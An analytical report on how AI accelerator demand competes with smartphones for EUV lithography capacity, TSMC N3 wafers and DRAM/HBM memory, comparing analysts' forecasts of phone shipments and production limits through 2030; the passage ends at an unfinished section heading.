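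Samsung's foundry has so far had more trouble finding customers than capacity. Thompson describes a lack of demand from large chip designers as the main problem for both Samsung and Intel. Patel said in March that almost nobody was making AI chips at Samsung apart from Nvidia, which was about to launch one there. Exynos therefore helps fill fabs that might otherwise be partly idle. It can also help AI indirectly, because each Exynos that replaces a Qualcomm processor in a Samsung phone frees some capacity at TSMC.

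Samsung does not publish how it divides its EUV time, so outsiders can't tell how much of it goes to chips for its phones. Its largest choice may be how to divide its memory output between AI and phones.

### How fab owners secure EUV tools

Logic and memory makers own separate EUV tools, so the order in which ASML supplies these companies affects the balance between logic and memory capacity. Years later, the chipmakers, not ASML, decide whether those tools print phone chips or AI chips.

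ASML's customers also secure their places in line by ordering early and paying part of the price upfront. Some already want tools for 2030. Morningstar reports that customers began making down payments on their orders in the second quarter of 2026, which gave ASML the confidence to expand.

Down payments move some of the risk from ASML to the fab owners, much as prepayments move it from TSMC to the chip designers. ASML needs this protection because its expansion could come just before a slump. In Morningstar's pessimistic scenario, ASML's sales stop growing in 2029 and 2030 while customers absorb the tools they already bought.

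Patel says ASML has also been restrained about price. He says an EUV tool cost about $150 million at first and will cost about $400 million by 2028, but that ASML has never raised the price by more than the tool's capabilities improved. As with TSMC, customers that can pay more do not automatically get more, and ordering early matters a great deal. ASML has published no rule for choosing between customers when it can't supply them all.

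In July, an analyst asked Wei whether competitors might take more of ASML's production and build their own large fabs. Wei replied that technology, manufacturing and customer trust mattered most, and did not say how many tools TSMC had secured. On the same call, TSMC said it expected no bottleneck in its expansion because it worked with suppliers well in advance. In October, its finance chief, Wendell Huang, again said that TSMC worked with suppliers, but acknowledged that equipment was in short supply.

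## Memory chips, where phones and AI accelerators also compete

Phones and AI accelerators also need DRAM, the working memory that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make on their own EUV tools. DRAM accounts for about 42% of the EUV time in Patel's calculation for a gigawatt of accelerators. AI's demand for memory has hurt phone makers more than its demand for N3 wafers has, and has also reduced the number of processors they need.

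### EUV in memory fabs

Only the finest layers of a DRAM chip need EUV. ASML gives a figure of about 5 EUV exposures per wafer for DRAM as a whole in 2025, compared with about 20 for N3, but the number varies by company and generation. The industry calls the recent DRAM generations 1a, 1b and 1c, or 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma. Micron began using EUV in production only with 1-gamma, later than Samsung and SK Hynix.

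The number of EUV layers in memory chips is rising. On ASML's July 2026 investor call, Fouquet said that memory makers were increasingly replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures, which cost less. Patel says EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of an N3 wafer, but a percentage in the teens for DRAM.

Memory makers now buy about half of ASML's new machines, measured by value. Their share of ASML's system sales was 35% in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025), 51% in the first quarter of 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026) and 49% in the second (ASML, 2026). Their purchases rose from about €2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €3.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while logic makers' purchases fell from €3.6 billion to €3.4 billion. ASML expected its 2026 system sales to grow by over 75% in memory and over 25% in advanced logic.

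These shares include DUV tools and measuring equipment, so they don't show who gets the EUV tools, but ASML's regional sales allow a rough estimate. In the first quarter of 2026, EUV brought in 66% of system sales, and Mujtaba puts South Korea's share of all system sales at 45% and China's at 19%. ASML can't sell EUV tools to China, so the other 81% of sales included all 66 points of EUV and 15 points of other equipment. Even if South Korea had bought all of that other equipment, 30 of its 45 points would still have been EUV. South Korea therefore accounted for at least 45% (30/66) of that quarter's EUV sales and at most 68% (45/66).

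Samsung and SK Hynix dominate chipmaking in South Korea, and most of what they make is memory. Samsung uses some of its tools for logic, which lowers the estimate of memory's share, but Micron buys EUV tools in other countries, which raises it. About half is a reasonable guess for memory makers' share of new EUV tools in early 2026. A single quarter's figures can be unusual, because a few tools change the percentages a lot.

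If that share lasts, the mix of new tools will suit AI systems fairly well, since it is close to the 42% in Patel's calculation. But DRAM fabs also have to supply phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

### What one accelerator takes from phones

HBM, the stacked DRAM in accelerators, takes up much more wafer area than ordinary DRAM of the same capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that it takes about three times as much, and nearly four times as much with HBM4, the version in Rubin. They expect the ratio to rise again with the next version, HBM4E.

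AI companies accept this because HBM is far faster. An accelerator constantly moves a model's data in and out of memory, and all the connections have to fit along the edges of the chip. Patel calculates that one HBM4 stack, which takes up 11 to 13 mm of edge, moves about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of edge would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less. Ordinary DRAM would provide about four times as much memory per wafer, but the accelerators would spend much of their time waiting for data.

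Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, suggested that slower memory might be good enough for AI agents that work for hours without a person waiting. Dylan Patel disagreed, saying that AI companies could already sell a slower service at a much lower price but don't, because customers prefer speed even for long tasks. He was describing current customers, and their preference could change if memory became expensive enough.

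A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4. If HBM takes four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the same area could have produced 1,152 GB of ordinary DRAM. A high-end iPhone has about 12 GB, so the HBM for one GPU displaces the memory for about 96 of these phones.

The GPU also relies on the memory attached to its host processor. According to Chiam and colleagues, each Vera processor comes with 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. In Nvidia's standard rack, two GPUs share one Vera.

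| Memory for one Rubin GPU | Capacity | Equivalent in ordinary DRAM | Phones with 12 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 288 GB | 1,152 GB | 96 |
| Half of a Vera processor's memory | 768 GB | 768 GB | 64 |
| Total | 1,056 GB | 1,920 GB | 160 |

At a ratio of three to one, the total would be 136 phones. If cheap phones have 4 GB each, one GPU takes the memory of 480 of them.

By this measure, an accelerator displaces more phones through its memory than through its logic chips. The roughly 350,000 GPUs in a gigawatt of Rubin systems displace about 34 million phone processors and the memory for 56 million phones.

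The memory in each accelerator is also growing. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin have 50% more HBM per device than Blackwell, and that Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. AMD is adding 50% between its MI350 and MI400. AI companies would therefore need more DRAM wafers even if they bought the same number of accelerators.

### How much memory a fall in consumer sales would free

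Chiam and colleagues model what would happen if shipments of consumer devices fell by 10%, 25% or 50%. The first three columns below are their figures, with memory in billions of gigabits. The last two assume that all the freed capacity goes to Rubin systems, at the equivalent of 1,920 GB per GPU.

| Cut in consumer shipments | DRAM freed | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | Rubin GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
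| 10% | 11.1 billion Gb | About 3% | 0.7 million | 2 GW |
| 25% | 27.7 billion Gb | About 7% | 1.8 million | 5 GW |
| 50% | 55.4 billion Gb | About 14% | 3.6 million | 10 GW |

If memory makers used the wafers freed by the 25% cut for HBM, they would raise HBM supply by 20% to 27%. Chiam and colleagues note that the cut would free nearly 80% as many bits as this year's entire HBM demand, but those are bits of ordinary DRAM, and the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM.

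The same figures imply that HBM is less than 9% of DRAM demand in bits. Since HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it takes between 22% and 28% of DRAM wafer area. AI's total share of DRAM is higher because AI servers also need ordinary DRAM.

The scenarios also imply that consumer devices account for about 28% of DRAM demand, since halving their shipments frees 14%. Patel said in the same month that consumer devices made up more than half of memory demand. He may have been including flash storage, since phones and PCs use a larger share of flash than of DRAM. If he meant DRAM alone, the two figures from his firm conflict, and a fall in consumer sales would free almost twice as much DRAM as the table shows.

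Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10% to 15% in 2026. They thought this would not change the overall shortage, partly because growing demand for server memory would more than absorb the memory this freed. They also believed memory makers had already planned for this drop. If so, the supply AI companies were expecting already included the freed memory, which could not add to it later in the year.

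The latest forecasts are close to the upper end of that range. The research firm IDC expects phone and PC shipments to each fall by about 14% in 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). If memory demand fell in proportion, that would free about 4% of DRAM. IDC expects both markets to be roughly a quarter smaller by 2027 than in 2025, which matches the second row of the table in units. The drop in memory demand will probably be smaller than in that row, because most of the lost phone sales are of cheap models with little DRAM.

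### From memory prices to phone prices

The shortage reaches phone buyers through the price of memory. In Patel's example, the 12 GB of DRAM in an iPhone cost Apple up to about $50 at the old price of $3 to $4 per gigabyte. By March 2026 the price had tripled to about $12 per gigabyte, raising the cost to nearly $150. Flash storage had also become more expensive, so Patel put the total increase at about $150 per phone. He expected buyers to pay $250 more, which is consistent with Apple keeping a gross margin of about 40%.

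Memory prices have risen further since then. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported in October that memory costs had risen about 350% since the previous year. If the DRAM in Patel's iPhone example rose by the same percentage, it would now cost about $190. But the increase slowed to a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter, after rises of roughly 50% to 100% in each of the preceding quarters.

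*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) describes IDC's August forecast that the average phone price would rise 27.6% in 2026, from about $455 to $581. Gangwar reports that IDC now expects a rise of 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Phone companies will still earn $650 billion in 2027, slightly more than in 2026, from 12.6% fewer phones.

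The average phone price overstates how much the price of a given phone has risen. As GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out, the average rises when cheap phones leave the market, even if the prices of all other phones stay the same.

### Why cheap phones disappear first

Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one. At Patel's prices, the memory in a $150 phone with 4 GB of DRAM would have gone from $14 to $48, and the extra $34 is 23% of the phone's price. For a $1,000 iPhone with 12 GB, the increase of about $100 is 10%. Makers of cheap phones also have thinner margins, so they can't absorb much of the increase, and Patel says they have generally not had long-term contracts for memory. Apple usually has contracts lasting three months to a year, which delay the effect of higher prices.

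Sales in the third quarter of 2026 followed this pattern, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

| Company | Phones shipped, Q3 2026 | Change from Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 57.8 million | −5% |
| Apple | 56.5 million | None |
| Xiaomi | 30.7 million | −29% |
| OPPO | 23.4 million | −39% |
| vivo | 19.3 million | −33% |
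| All companies | 254.7 million | −20% |

Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo together shipped about 37 million fewer phones than a year earlier, more than half of the total fall of 64 million. Africa had the steepest regional decline, at 39%. Some people there and in other poor markets have turned to refurbished smartphones or basic phones with hardly any memory.

Companies shipped 533 million phones costing less than $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar. That is a fall of 353 million, but the whole market shrinks by only 314 million, so shipments of phones costing $200 or more would rise by 39 million, or about 5%. Some of these are probably the same models at higher prices, since a phone whose price goes from $180 to $220 moves from one group to the other. Even so, a large fall in shipments of expensive phones is unlikely under IDC's forecast.

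### How many processor wafers this frees

When phone makers sell fewer phones, they order fewer processors. The fall in sales seems to be moving up the supply chain. IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026) reports, citing the research firm Counterpoint, that major Android companies have cut production orders and that several contract manufacturers have reduced capacity as a result. But IDC found that some companies had raised production plans because they expected components to be even harder to get in 2027. Building phones early postpones the fall in processor orders, and could make it steeper later if the phones don't sell.

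Most of the missing phones would not have used N3. Phones under $200 generally have processors made on older nodes, which use little or no EUV. The N3 phone wafers go to iPhones and the best Android phones, whose sales have held up much better.

If Apple ordered two-thirds of the 437,000 N3 phone wafers planned for 2026 and still needs them all, while other companies need 20% fewer than they ordered, about 29,000 wafers would become available for AI chips. That is enough for roughly 0.5 gigawatts of Rubin systems. If every company had instead cut its orders by 14%, in line with phone sales, 61,000 wafers would become available, enough for 1.1 gigawatts. Apple's two-thirds share is an assumption, but any split in which Apple takes most of the wafers gives a similar result.

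Apple's product schedule may keep some phones on N3 for longer. Apple launched the iPhone 18 Pro models and a foldable phone in September 2026 but delayed the basic iPhone 18 until 2027. Semiconductor Today notes that this extends sales of the iPhone 17, whose processor uses N3. Apple also shipped extra iPhones to shops before expected price rises, so demand may have weakened somewhat despite its flat third quarter.

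The lost cheap phones free some memory, but not much. If each of the 353 million had 4 GB, they would have used about 11 billion gigabits, or slightly under 3% of 2026 DRAM demand. Chiam and colleagues expect a 10% cut in all consumer devices to free about the same amount. Phone companies are also putting less memory in some of the models they still make, which frees a bit more.

### Patel's forecast of 800 million phones

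In March 2026, Patel said phone sales might drop to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. The 2026 figure was much too low, and the table compares it with later forecasts. The percentage for Patel uses IDC's total of 1.27 billion phones in 2025.

| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Phones in 2026 | Phones in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | March | 800 million (−37%) | 500–600 million |
| IDC | August | −16.7% | About 1,025 million |
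| Omdia | November | −12% | A smaller decline |
| Counterpoint | November | −13.9% | −6% |
| IDC | December | 1,090 million (−14.0%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |

IDC's December totals come from 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese report on the forecast. They put 2026 shipments about 290 million above Patel's figure.

The quarterly counts already rule out his forecast. Omdia counted 298.5 million phones in the first quarter and 254.7 million in the third, about 553 million in total. To end the year at 800 million, the industry would have had to ship 247 million in the second and fourth quarters combined, fewer than in the third quarter alone. But Omdia reported a fall of only 4% in the second quarter.

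Patel's error came partly from his claim that annual sales had already fallen to about 1.1 billion, well below IDC's count for 2025. He also expected the fall to come sooner than it did. Shipments grew by 1% in the first quarter, and the sharp drop came only in the third, when they fell by 20% according to Omdia and Counterpoint and by 22% according to IDC. *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a Counterpoint analyst who said it was the second quarter in a row to feel the full impact of the memory crisis.

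Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, published a closer forecast in the same month, in which Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10% to 15%. It isn't clear why Patel's figure was so different. He was right that cheap phones would be affected most, and he also noted that halving phone sales would free much less than half of the memory used in phones.

Patel's forecast for 2027 also looks far too low. Gangwar reports that IDC has cut its own forecast for that year by 72 million phones since August, but its new figure of 953 million is still at least 350 million more than Patel expected. Anyone using Patel's numbers would greatly overestimate how much capacity phones will give up to AI.

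### Price in memory, rationing at TSMC

While TSMC rations its wafers, memory makers have let prices rise until some customers stop buying. Phone companies now pay about four and a half times the price they paid for memory a year earlier, and many have stopped making their cheapest models. Wei ruled out this kind of price increase for TSMC's wafers.

AI companies can pay these prices much more easily. Patel estimates that about 30% of the $600 billion that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, or about $180 billion, will go to memory. Part of that is the margin Nvidia adds when it sells memory in its systems.

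Many buyers have secured their memory in advance, so price alone does not decide who gets it. According to 快科技, IDC estimates that multi-year supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity. Phone companies without such agreements have to compete for the rest. As at TSMC, customers that commit early are better off. But a phone company that commits late pays several times more for memory, while at TSMC it would mainly risk getting fewer wafers.

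High prices for ordinary DRAM have also given memory makers less reason to switch to HBM. If a gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for four times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer, even before the cost of stacking the chips. When ordinary DRAM cost $3.50 per gigabyte, HBM had to sell for $14. At $12, HBM has to sell for $48. Memory makers had agreed prices for much of their 2026 HBM before ordinary DRAM became so expensive. Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM had come close to those on HBM or passed them.

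This gives phone and PC makers some protection, since a memory maker may now earn as much from selling to them as from HBM. But they are protected only if they pay the higher price and outbid server buyers, who also need ordinary DRAM. Much of the DRAM that phone makers can no longer afford may therefore go into AI data centres as ordinary server memory rather than HBM.

AI companies will probably have to pay more to get more HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected this to become clearer in 2027, after the next round of price negotiations. If memory makers then move more wafers to HBM, ordinary DRAM will become scarcer and more expensive, which will again weaken their reason to switch. AI companies can keep raising their offers for much longer than makers of cheap phones.

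Gangwar reports that IDC expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first, with no relief for phones before the second half of 2028. According to 快科技, IDC expects phone shipments to recover by only 3.1% that year, to 982 million.

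## Whether EUV tools are the limit, and how the limit could loosen

EUV tools are probably not the main limit on AI accelerator production in 2026 and 2027, but they likely will be from about 2028. An input is a limit if increasing that input alone would lead to more accelerators.

Suppose chipmakers could use 550,000 N3 wafers and 1.53 million DRAM wafers for Rubin systems. At Patel's ratios, the N3 wafers would be enough for 10 gigawatts, but the DRAM wafers would limit output to 9. Only extra DRAM wafers would raise output, up to 10 gigawatts. Beyond that, chipmakers would need more of both.

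### What limits production in 2026 and 2027

Patel sees cleanroom space as the main limit on wafer production, as do Chiam and colleagues. A cleanroom is the part of a fab that holds the tools, and its air must be almost free of particles. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, because it had to finish new buildings before it could install more equipment.

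Memory makers are also short of fab space. According to Patel, they lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for three or four years. They began building again only after memory prices rose, so he expects little new space before late 2027 or 2028. Micron bought an existing fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips to get space sooner.

Patel exaggerates when he says there is nowhere to put more tools. ASML raised its plan for 2026 from 60 low-NA tools to about 65, so its customers must have had room for a few more. Extra cleanroom space would not be enough by itself, because customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's EUV output through 2027. A company with an empty cleanroom would have to wait for EUV tools or take them from an older production line. But an extra EUV tool does little without floor space for the many other machines each wafer has to go through. Cleanroom space is the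 tighter limit for now, but perhaps not by much.

Chiam and colleagues call logic wafers the dominant bottleneck, but expect that accelerator designers who got more wafers would quickly run short of HBM. Memory makers are also struggling to produce HBM4 with acceptable yields at the speed Nvidia wants, about 11 gigabits per second per pin.

Packaging has become less of a problem. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its N3 output, since extra packaging lines are useless without wafers. Other companies can also do some of the packaging. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's EMIB to different degrees. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of TSMC's July call, TSMC said that packaging was still short and that competitors' packaging would help it sell more wafers. But TSMC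 is already selling all the N3 wafers it can make, so more packaging alone would add little in the near term.

Power limits how many accelerators companies can run rather than how many chipmakers can produce, but few companies would keep buying chips they could not switch on. In October, TSMC found from its own checks of American data centres that cloud companies were well prepared, according to 张.

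The table applies the test to both periods.

| Input | Would more of it alone raise output in 2026–27? | In 2028–30? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom space | Yes, if tools were available to fill it | Less, as new fabs open |
| Memory | A little | Possibly, if memory makers get too few EUV tools |
| Packaging | A little | Probably not |
| Power | Probably not | Possibly, if AI takes most EUV capacity |
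| EUV tools | A little | Probably yes |

### Why EUV tools become the limit around 2028

New buildings will relieve the shortage of cleanroom space before ASML can greatly increase the number of EUV tools. 张 reports that TSMC plans to start production at four new N3 fabs: one in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, another in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide, including packaging plants.

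If each of the four N3 fabs made 30,000 wafers a month, together they would need 49 EUV tools at Patel's speed of 75 wafers an hour, or 24 at twice that speed. ASML plans to make about 85 tools in 2027. If memory makers took half, about 43 would remain for all logic makers, which also need tools for N2 and other new processes. TSMC can take some tools from its N5 lines, but it would then make fewer N5 wafers.

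Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, which seems to conflict with statements from TSMC and ASML. In July 2026, TSMC said it did not foresee "any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". In October, ASML said its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, starting a year earlier than Patel's forecast might suggest.

All three can be right because they are about different things. TSMC was talking about its own plans, which it makes with its suppliers well in advance. It can carry out a plan based on the tools it expects to receive and still leave customers short of chips. ASML compared its capacity with the forecasts of all its customers, including memory makers and new companies. TSMC could receive every tool it ordered while ASML's other customers waited.

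The dates are also consistent once installation time is included. TSMC was already moving equipment into its second Arizona fab in October 2026, but production there will not begin until the third quarter of 2027. Many of the tools that ASML cannot deliver in 2027 would therefore have started making chips in 2028.

If customers want more tools in 2027 than ASML can make, they must expect to have space to install them. ASML's warning therefore suggests that tools will become the limit at the early end of Patel's range. But the warning rests on customers' forecasts, which may be too high. According to 郑, Wei also said in October that he could not tell whether the gap between chip supply and demand would grow or shrink.

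### Whether power could run out first

Patel thinks power will be easier to expand than chip production because there are many ways to generate it. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, including ship engines, converted aircraft engines and fuel cells. Companies can also afford to pay more for electricity. Patel estimates that doubling its price would raise the cost of running an older Hopper GPU from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

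He also thinks the existing American grid could power more data centres. It can supply about a terawatt, but some of that capacity is needed only on the hottest days of the year. Batteries or extra power plants could cover those peaks, which might free 20% of its capacity, or 200 gigawatts, for data centres.

This is convincing for tens of gigawatts a year, but less so for the 200 gigawatts a year that Patel calculates as the EUV ceiling in 2030. His figures count only the power that servers draw. Cooling and losses add 20% to 30%, so data centres would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of new supply every year. The spare grid capacity would last less than a year at that rate. Patel expects the other sources to add hundreds of gigawatts in total by the end of the decade, not hundreds every year.

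Workers could also run short. Dwarkesh Patel says about 5,000 people were working on a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas. At that ratio, building 200 gigawatts a year would take more than 800,000 people, about the number of electricians in the United States. Dylan Patel expects companies to reduce this number by assembling larger sections of data centres in factories, and some construction would happen in other countries. Power is therefore unlikely to be the main limit unless AI takes most of the world's EUV capacity.

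### Getting more from each EUV tool

Upgrading existing tools is the fastest way to loosen the limit. If the roughly 340 tools in fabs at the end of 2026 became 10% faster on average, the gain would equal 34 extra tools, more than half of ASML's output for the year. Upgrades also need almost no new floor space. They are already a large business for ASML, whose revenue from servicing and upgrading tools reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But as Nordqvist points out, the rest of the factory has to keep pace. If etching is already at full capacity, a faster EUV tool won't increase the fab's output.

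Chipmakers could also use fewer EUV layers per chip. Each layer removed from N3 would save 55,000 exposures per gigawatt, or 2.7% of Patel's total. Some savings come from printing a layer in one exposure instead of two, while others would require going back to DUV multi-patterning. Multi-patterning adds steps, which makes little sense while floor space is scarce, but it could become worthwhile after 2028 if fabs have space and still can't get enough EUV tools. ASML is also expanding DUV production, according to Sterling and Vifflin.

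Changing the layers usually means a new version of the process, so most of the benefit would go to future chips. Newer nodes do not clearly need fewer layers, since N2 needs about as many as N3. Making chips smaller also saves exposures, because each wafer holds more chips. TSMC's A13, a refined version of its A14 process, reduces a chip's area by more than 6%, and TSMC plans to start volume production in 2029.

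High-NA tools will help later because they print finer patterns, so one exposure can replace two or more low-NA exposures on the most demanding layers. Intel plans to use them for some of its Panther Lake processors. In a joint announcement with ASML, TSMC (2026) said it would start using them in high-volume production in 2030. Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production by then, according to 张.

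High-NA tools have a disadvantage for large AI chips because, with today's 6-inch masks, they can print a field of only 26 by 16.5 mm, half the size of a low-NA field. A phone processor fits easily in that field, but a Rubin-sized die is too large for it. Chipmakers would have to split the design into smaller dies or print the die in two parts and join the patterns precisely, which is called stitching.

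ASML and TSMC want to solve this with 12-inch masks, which would also raise the tools' output. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and use the masks in production by 2033, but the announcement does not give the size of the increase in output. High-NA is therefore unlikely to add much accelerator capacity before the end of 2030.

A different kind of machine could bypass ASML's limits. Some companies are trying to use particle accelerators to produce light for lithography, at the EUV wavelength or a shorter one. Patel thinks this could eventually disrupt the industry, but considers anything simple and easy to scale very unlikely by 2030.

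### Why new fabs may not help

A new fab can raise production when cleanroom space is the limit, but when EUV tools are the limit, it mostly changes where the tools go. If ASML makes 110 tools in a year and a new company buys 20, other chipmakers get 90, and the total number of exposures stays the same.

Moving EUV tools from an experienced chipmaker to a new one could even reduce production. If 70% of an accelerator's dies work at the experienced company and 40% at the new one, the move would cut the number of working chips from those tools by 43%.

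The supply of EUV tools is the main problem with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas. Patel says Musk wants it to process a million wafers a month, more than any company now makes on a single node. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, Terafab would need about 400 tools running at 75 wafers an hour, or 200 at 150. That is roughly two to four years of ASML's output at the rate planned for 2028.

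Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two but could not quickly develop a process for making advanced chips. Wei also thinks this is hard. In April, he said of Terafab and Intel, "There are no shortcuts" (TechSoda, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, 2026). By October, TSMC was discussing using some of Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC ran the factory. This arrangement would reduce the risk of poor yields but would not add any EUV tools.

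Terafab could still increase the supply of tools by giving ASML a reason to expand. Sterling and Vifflin report that ASML's finance chief, Dassen, told reporters in July that the company's expansion plans took Terafab's needs into account. The extra tools would help other chipmakers only if Terafab bought fewer than ASML had added for it.

Samsung and Intel already have EUV tools and may not be using all of them fully. At Patel's figure for tool speed, ten idle tools could print the N3 and N5 layers for about 5 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year, if the chips and yields were comparable. Memory makers would still have to supply the DRAM, and accelerator designers would have to adapt their chips to a different process. That adaptation takes years, so large gains are unlikely before 2028. Using idle tools would increase production, but new fabs at Samsung and Intel would compete with TSMC's for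 the same supply of new EUV tools.

### Could AI go back to older nodes?

Fabs can make 7 nm chips with DUV alone, so older nodes could be used to make chips without EUV tools. In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel suggests making modern accelerators on N7. He points out that Nvidia's A100, an N7 chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. By his figure, the newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times more. Some of that improvement comes from better design, which Nvidia could apply to a new N7 chip.

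N7 compares even better per unit of silicon, because the B100 has two large dies and the A100 has one. On Dwarkesh Patel's figures, each B100 die is only about 1.6 times as fast as an A100. Dylan Patel gives a wider range for Blackwell, 1,000 to 2,000 trillion operations per second, which would make each die 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast.

The A100 also doesn't support the number formats that AI companies now prefer. Newer accelerators gain much of their speed by storing values in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which lets them do more calculations with the same silicon and memory traffic. A redesigned N7 chip could use these formats too.

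Dylan Patel replies that counting operations leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data. Large models run on many chips at once. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 160 GPUs to serve one of its models. Patel estimates that data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between nearby chips, and about 0.1 terabytes a second between racks. Older nodes fit less computing power on each chip, so more of the data has to travel over the slower connections.

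His main evidence is a comparison of Hopper and Blackwell. He says Blackwell performs about 20 times better when both run models from DeepSeek and Kimi at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second. Based on the number of operations, one would expect it to perform only two or three times better.

But this gap is almost no evidence of how much performance an older node loses. Both chips use versions of TSMC's 4 nm process, and Dylan Patel himself says they are on the same node, so the difference must come mainly from design, packaging, memory and networking. For example, a Blackwell rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links, while a standard Hopper server connects eight. Nvidia could build a similar network around N7 chips, so the example partly supports Dwarkesh Patel's argument.

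Dylan Patel accepts that some improvements would carry over to N7, but says others would not. He also points out that packaging improvements for N7 chips would probably work for N3 chips too. N3 will therefore stay ahead, but its lead is no reason to reject N7 chips if AI companies can't get more N3 wafers.

He is right, though, that smaller transistors let a chip do more before it has to communicate with another chip. The A100, built on N7, has 54 billion transistors on one die, while each of Rubin's two dies has about 168 billion. An N7 system would need about three times as many dies for the same number of transistors, and would lose more time and power to communication between them.

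The total loss is therefore probably more than threefold, but the comparison of Hopper and Blackwell does not show that it would be 20-fold. The loss also depends on how quickly the work must be done. Dylan Patel says Anthropic could probably cut the price of one of its models to a quarter or a fifth by running it at half the speed. N7 chips would be at less of a disadvantage on such slow tasks than on those that need quick answers.

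Designers can also put more dies in one package. The Chinese technology company Huawei moved from one die to two in its Ascend accelerators. Tesla's Dojo joined 25 chips in a package the size of a wafer, but it had no room for HBM and was poorly suited to the models behind today's chatbots. Larger packages are also harder to cool and supply with data.

### How much computing power N7 could add

Dwarkesh Patel guesses that TSMC makes about as many N7 wafers as N3 wafers, around 150,000 a month. TSMC's revenue supports this. N7 brought in $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which would be about 137,000 wafers a month at an assumed price of $10,000 each.

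The table shows how much Rubin capacity these wafers could replace if TSMC used all of them for AI. It uses Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt.

| Performance of an N3 wafer compared with an N7 wafer | N7 wafers needed to match one gigawatt of Rubin | Rubin capacity matched by a year of N7 output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 165,000 | 10 GW |
| 5 times | 275,000 | 6 GW |
| 10 times | 550,000 | 3 GW |
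| 20 times | 1,100,000 | 1.5 GW |

If an N7 wafer were as good as an N3 wafer, TSMC's yearly N7 output would be enough for 30 gigawatts, less than the 50 or 100 that Dwarkesh Patel hoped N7 might add. It would be enough for 60 if a gigawatt needs only half as many wafers as Dylan Patel says, which is possible. Realistically, N7 wafers would perform worse, so the useful gain is much smaller.

TSMC also can't give all its N7 capacity to AI without taking it from other customers. To add much more, it would have to build new DUV production lines, which it may have the space for by 2028. Older chips also use more power for the same work.

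The memory, which takes about 42% of the EUV time in Patel's calculation, would still need EUV. Any extra HBM for the larger number of N7 chips would add to that time.

N7 is therefore useful as reserve capacity but can't replace N3. Companies could order more chips with existing N7 designs fairly soon, but a new accelerator designed for modern number formats would probably not ship in volume before 2028 or 2029. Dylan Patel agrees that AI companies might turn to N7 if computing power becomes valuable enough.

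### Moving phones to older nodes

Phone companies could move to older nodes and leave N3 to AI chips. The N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026 would be enough for the logic chips in about 8 gigawatts of Rubin systems.

However, moving phone processors from N3 to N5 would save little EUV time. An N5 wafer needs about 30% fewer exposures, but the same processor would be larger on N5, so fewer would fit on each wafer. If the processor's area grew by 30%, each processor would need 9% less EUV time, and if it grew by 43%, there would be no saving.

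Moving phones to a version of N7 without EUV would avoid these exposures, but it would take up much of the N7 capacity that AI companies might want. If phone processors were about three times larger on N7, as the transistor counts of the A100 and Rubin suggest, replacing 437,000 N3 wafers would take around 1.35 million N7 wafers, more than 80% of TSMC's yearly N7 output. Phone companies would have to design simpler processors, and customers would notice the shorter battery life or slower performance.

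The most expensive phones, by contrast, are moving to the newer N2 node. Chiam and colleagues expect companies that can't get enough N3 wafers to move directly to N2 or sell existing products for longer. Companies can start selling older phones for longer immediately, but this frees N3 wafers only if those phones use chips made on an older node. Designing a new processor for N5 or N7 would take much longer, and it would be hard to sell in an expensive phone.

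### Making more memory with each EUV exposure

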